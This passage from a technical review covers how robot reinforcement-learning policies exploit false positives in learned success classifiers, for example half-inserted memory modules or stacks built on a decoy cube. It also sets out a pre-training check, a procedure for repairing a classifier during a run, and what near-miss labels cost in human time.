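For a thresholded classifier, an outcome's average reward is its acceptance rate. Suppose the classifier accepts 95% of seated modules, 10% of half-inserted ones and nothing else. If 2% of attempts seat the module and 20% end halfway, the average acceptance rate is about 4%. Half-inserted modules are accepted more often than that, so early training makes them more common. The rule predicts that they will become rarer again once more frequent successes push the average above 10%. The rule ignores discounting, which further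 favors the near miss if the robot reaches it sooner than it would seat the module.

The average has to cover the attempts that a near miss can replace. In the stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. The researchers therefore compared the scores of the two. They predicted that decoy stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. The share of decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

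### A check before policy training

Luo and colleagues turn this rule into a test that an engineer can run before training. The starting policy makes one set of attempts, a person or a simulator labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and the reward model scores them all. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Five of the nine cases show how it works:

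| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Score to compare | Wrong-object rate, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer with other drawers reset | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, Robometer with the decoy reset | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

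The "reset" rows use the repair described earlier, in which the simulator returns unmentioned objects to their starting positions before the model scores the images. Policies trained this way also did well on the real arm, with 18.3% success and 10.8% wrong-object failures. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

The predictions were right in all nine cases, and the researchers had made seven of them before training. This is good evidence that the check works for these two tasks and this kind of near miss. But it can't detect a failure that the starting policy never produces. Staged near misses can help, because they show whether the classifier would accept a failure that the policy hasn't reached yet.

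The researchers also recommend measuring outcomes independently of the reward during training, and adding negatives that show the same action on a different object. Training more gently only delays the problem. In a second set of Robometer runs, which started from a different policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40.

### Repairing the classifier during a run

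If a classifier passes these tests and the policy still finds a false positive, the engineer can repair the classifier and continue. No published study tests the whole procedure below, and the evidence for the individual steps varies.

1. **Pause the robot and check accepted attempts by hand.** The engineer should pick these attempts at random, not by highest score. If 15% of accepted attempts are false, a sample of 20 contains at least one of them 96% of the time. The person should use evidence that the classifier doesn't have, for example by pressing on the module. *CriticHack* supports independent checks of this kind, but the sample size is simple arithmetic. A sudden drop in the time to acceptance is a reason to check early. In the drawer attempts that Robometer accepted, it did so at step 236 on average for the wrong drawer and step 295 for the right one.

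2. **Label the false positives and sort them by failure mode.** Each attempt should go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set, because its frames look so alike. As with staged near misses, the engineer should add successes from the same period. Neither HIL-SERL's developers nor Zhao and colleagues measured what such corrections contribute. The rule for dividing the attempts rests on reasoning.

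3. **Retrain on the old and new examples together.** The best evidence comes from *CriticHack*, where the researchers trained a small drawer classifier on 384 labeled attempts. Of these, 288 came from policies in earlier experiments, including some that had trained on a learned reward. Six policies trained with this classifier as the reward gained 15.8 points in success, with no increase in wrong-object failures. Robometer, from the same starting policy, gave 8.4 points more success and 3.8 points more wrong-object failures. But the researchers finished the classifier before those policies began training, so they didn't test a repair in the middle of a run. They also didn't train a version without the policies' own attempts, which would have shown how much those examples contributed.

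4. **Test the new classifier on old and new near misses.** Retraining can fix one failure mode and bring back another, so the engineer should compare the results row by row and reject the update if any row gets clearly worse. Successes need a test as well, since the new classifier may have become too strict. This step rests on reasoning. The balanced-accuracy test in *EvoHIL* wouldn't be enough, because a classifier that accepted all 20 half-inserted modules in the opening example would pass it with 99%.

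5. **Recalculate the rewards in the replay buffer.** Otherwise the policy keeps learning from the old false rewards. Off-policy VICE and RAQ do this too, but Singh and colleagues didn't test what it contributes, so the case for it is mainly reasoning. There is a complication if acceptance ends an attempt. The buffer then marks the half-inserted module as a final state, and changing its reward from 1 to 0 teaches the algorithm that nothing good can follow. The engineer should remove that mark as well, so that the state can regain value as a step on the way to full insertion.

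6. **Resume training, and check again soon.** The policy's value estimates still reflect the old rewards, so it makes sense to train on the corrected buffer for a while before the robot moves again. If the policy now does little except repeat the exploit, an earlier saved copy may be a better starting point. Both suggestions rest on reasoning. The next check should come early, because a policy that has lost one source of false reward may soon find another.

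## What near-miss labels cost

A count of labels understates the work that goes into a success classifier. Labeling an image takes one press of a button, and Luo and colleagues need only about five minutes to record 1,200 labeled images for a task. The work around the labels takes much longer, because someone has to stage the failures, reset the scene, judge doubtful cases, watch the robot train, and label new images when the camera, the lighting or the object changes.

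### What a count of labels leaves out

Luo and colleagues' five minutes cover about ten recordings of ordinary insertions. Each takes the operator about 30 seconds, but only ten of those are spent recording. A staged near miss probably takes at least as long, because the operator has to stop the module at a particular height or tilt.

Resetting the scene can take longer than all the labeling. The memory policy trained for 32,000 steps with at most 100 steps per attempt, so the robot made at least 320 attempts. A script reset the scene, but a person taking 15 seconds per reset would have needed at least 80 minutes. Luo and colleagues used human resets when they trained two arms to fit a timing belt over pulleys. That policy needed at least 540 attempts, so the resets would have taken more than two hours at the same pace.

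In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) trained success classifiers to score finished robot policies, not to reward policies in training. Collecting about 1,000 images for a classifier takes less than 10 minutes. Recording the 50 to 100 demonstrations for a second policy that resets the scene typically takes up to two hours. In total, a new task takes one to three hours of human effort.

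A failed reset can also look like a classifier error. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials of putting a toy eggplant in a sink and found three false successes, which they trace to the reset policy failing to restore the scene. Similarly, if a reset left a memory module in its slot, the next attempt would begin in a state that the classifier correctly accepts, and the policy would earn a reward for doing nothing. More negatives can't fix this, because the image does show a seated module.

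Staged failures are easy to judge because the operator knows what they staged. Images from the policy's own attempts need no staging, but someone has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) trained seven robot arms on twelve lifting and placing tasks and found that people often couldn't tell from a single camera whether an attempt had succeeded. They gave the classifier two extra side views. Zhou and colleagues estimate that checking 50 trials takes one to two minutes when the view is clear. A memory module that sits 1 mm too high would take longer to check because someone would have to press on it.

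How long someone has to watch the robot depends on how smoothly training goes. In *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, Kim, Saha and colleagues describe teaching a low-cost arm to pick up a cube, with training logs from December 2025 to February 2026. They gave rewards from the keyboard instead of training a classifier. Early on, camera or robot faults kept interrupting training, and after two to three hours the policy had learned nothing. They later found a bug in the code for resuming a run. After they confined the arm to a small space around the cube, they got a working policy in about 40 minutes. They still found resetting tedious and suggested it was time to stop assigning rewards by hand.

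Manual rewards can still take less work than training a classifier. Luo and colleagues used them for a task in which the robot whips a block out of a Jenga tower. A person had to reset the scene after every attempt anyway, so judging the outcome added little work. A classifier saves more time if the robot can reset the scene itself, or if the engineer will train several policies on the same task.

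Finally, labels can go out of date. Kalashnikov and colleagues collected data for 16 months and moved to a different laboratory partway through, which changed the lighting and backgrounds. They kept labeling images from the robots' attempts and retraining the classifier. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the lighting constant with a lamp over each robot, and their classifiers were still 96% accurate after two months and about 200 hours of operation. For the memory task, a fixed lamp and a rigid camera mount would probably take less work than relabeling, but a different motherboard would still require new near-miss examples.

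### Counting near misses instead of frames

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 negative frames from ten recordings of the module going in. If the module passes through the half-inserted state once per recording, the set contains only ten distinct near misses, all of the same kind. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little the other frames may add. If n frames come from recordings of m frames each, and any two frames from the same recording have correlation c, they are worth about

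n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent examples. With n = 1,000, m = 100 and c = 0.9, that is 11. Doubling the frame rate gives 2,000 labels, but they are still worth only 11 independent examples. Making ten more recordings raises the number to 22. The formula applies to averages, such as a measured error rate, so it is only a rough guide to how useful the frames are for training.

Near-miss labels are better counted by distinct near miss than by frame. A distinct near miss is a failure state that the operator has staged separately, with a new grip and approach. RLinf's keyboard-labeling tool stops once it has a set number of success and failure frames, so an operator could fill the failure quota by holding the module in one position.

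Kalashnikov and colleagues' procedure gives a closer count of distinct near misses. A person films a successful outcome, then a similar-looking failure, such as an object beside a plate instead of on it. They change the lighting, objects and background before filming the next pair, and continue for about 30 minutes per task. If each pair took two minutes, half an hour would produce 15 pairs, regardless of how many frames the cameras recorded.

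Later labels from the robots' own attempts brought the total to about 5,000 images per task. On images from a robot left out of training, the classifier accepted at most 2% of the failures on any task and rejected up to 10% of the successes. These figures don't separate near misses from easier failures.

A large count of failure examples can be misleading. *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues, 2021) used five demonstrations per task. A person guided the arms of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and touched a sensor on its head when the task was done. The software labeled every frame before the touch a failure, which gave 946 to 1,533 failure frames for each kitchen task. But each task's frames came from five runs that ended in success, so none shows a completed mistake, such as a carrot left beside the plate.

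Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, collected 6,400 images of a simulated Pepper grasping a cube. The 4,400 failures came from ten sessions and show the cube outside the robot's hand. The classifiers averaged 98% accuracy on test images. An extra frame takes almost no effort to collect in simulation, so a large number of images is weak evidence of effort or variety, and readers can't tell from it how many failures were close to a real grasp. Mouliets and colleagues list creating such datasets efficiently as an open challenge.

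### How the methods compare

The table shows what each method requires from people. A dash stands for a missing figure.

| Method | Positives | Human-labeled negatives | Queries | Reported human time | Repeated for each task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues | 200 frames | 1,000 frames, plus an unknown number of corrections | None | About 5 minutes | Yes |
| *PAKT* | 1,500 frames | 3,000 frames | None | — | Yes |
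| VICE-RAQ, Singh and colleagues | 80 images | None | 25–75 | — (robot time: 1–4 hours) | Yes |
| *RoboReward* | Up to 1,200 demonstrations per source dataset | Failures among more than 7,300 scored attempts; models generated the others | None | — | No |
| *AutoEval*, Zhou and colleagues | About 1,000 images, including negatives | Included in the 1,000 | None | Under 10 minutes | Yes, for each scene |
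| *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov and colleagues | About 5,000 images, including negatives | Included in the 5,000, though software labeled some | None | About 30 minutes, plus later labeling | Yes |
| Few demonstrations, Mohtasib and colleagues | 148–264 frames | 946–1,533 frames | None | — | Yes |
| Simulated images, Mouliets and colleagues | 2,000 images | 4,400 images | None | — | Yes |
| Keyboard rewards, Kim and colleagues | None | None | None; a person rewards successful attempts | About 40 minutes of supervised training | Yes |

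Fewer labels don't necessarily mean less work. Each VICE-RAQ query interrupts someone during a run that lasts hours, while an operator records the frames for HIL-SERL in one sitting. Singh and colleagues still consider VICE-RAQ's number of queries modest compared with the roughly 1,000 in an earlier method by Christiano and colleagues, which learned from people's preferences in simulation.

Any of these efforts is manageable for one task, but half an hour of filming for each of 300 tasks would take 150 hours, which explains the appeal of *RoboReward*'s generated labels. Kalashnikov and colleagues saved some of this work by reusing labels across tasks. A successful attempt at lifting the carrot also counts as a failure at lifting the banana, so one human label produces several examples. Reusing labels supplies wrong-object failures but no unfinished ones, so someone still has to film an object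 that has landed just beside the plate.

### Whether more labels give a better policy

None of the systems in the table has a plot of policy success against the number of near-miss labels, though such a study may exist elsewhere. The closest result is from Mohtasib and colleagues, who trained classifiers on one to ten demonstrations. Performance improved only slightly from five to ten, and they concluded that the improvement wasn't worth the extra effort. But they measured how well the classifiers labeled images, and didn't use the classifiers to train policies. Additional clean demonstrations also mostly repeat the same near misses, so the result doesn't show that new kinds of near miss would help as little.

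A useful plot would have to keep everything except the labels fixed, because Mouliets and colleagues trained policies on rewards from the same classifier and got success rates from almost 0% to 97%, depending on what information the policy received. Testing five numbers of near misses, with five training runs for each, would take about 22 hours of robot motion, not counting resets, if each run took 53 minutes as the memory policy's did. Staging the near misses would take a small fraction of that time.

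### A 30-minute budget for the memory module

Without such a plot, an engineer has to use judgment to divide the time. The budget below is an untested illustration. It assumes that the engineer has already recorded ten ordinary insertions, as in HIL-SERL, and that a script resets the arm. The times per item are guesses based on Luo and colleagues' 30 seconds per recording.

| Use | Time | What it buys |
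|---|---|---|
| Staged near misses for training | 12 minutes | 18 near misses, each with a matching success, at 40 seconds a pair |
| Held-out test set | 8 minutes | 16 near misses, at 30 seconds each |
| Checking accepted attempts during training | 10 minutes | 40 attempts, at 15 seconds each |

Training examples get the largest share because a gap in them can affect the whole run, especially if the classifier stays frozen. Six of the 18 near misses could show a module that is level but 1–2 mm too high, because this failure differs from success by only a pixel or two. The other three failure modes (the wrong slot, one raised end, and a module pushed up between the fingers) would get four each. If the operator holds each state for three seconds, the cameras record 540 near-miss frames, compared with about 50 in the ten ordinary insertions. The matching successes keep the classifier from using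 lighting or grip to predict the label.

The test set gets the smallest share because eight minutes of staging is enough to expose a serious fault but not to show that the classifier is reliable. With four near misses per failure mode, a classifier that accepts half of the modules with one raised end has a 94% chance of making at least one mistake on those four. If it makes no mistakes on all 16 near misses, its overall error rate on such failures could still be as high as 17%. Bringing that limit below 5% for each failure mode would take 240 near misses, or two hours of staging. That may be worthwhile if the classifier will be used to train many policies, but probably not if it will be used for only one.

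The operator spends the remaining ten minutes checking attempts that the classifier has accepted, because these can reveal failures that nobody thought to stage. The operator could check ten attempts at a time by pressing on each module. The first round should come early, before the policy has had much practice at an exploit. If 15% of the accepted attempts are false, checking ten at random has an 80% chance of finding at least one. If the first round reveals a new kind of failure, the engineer can stop the checks and use the other seven and a half minutes to collect about 11 new training pairs that show that failure.

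The best way to divide time between checking accepted attempts and building the test set depends on whether an operator is present. In HIL-SERL, an operator is already there to correct the robot and can check some accepted attempts between corrections, which frees time for a larger test set. If the robot trains unattended, cutting the ten minutes of checks would be risky because nobody looks at what the policy is doing at any other time.
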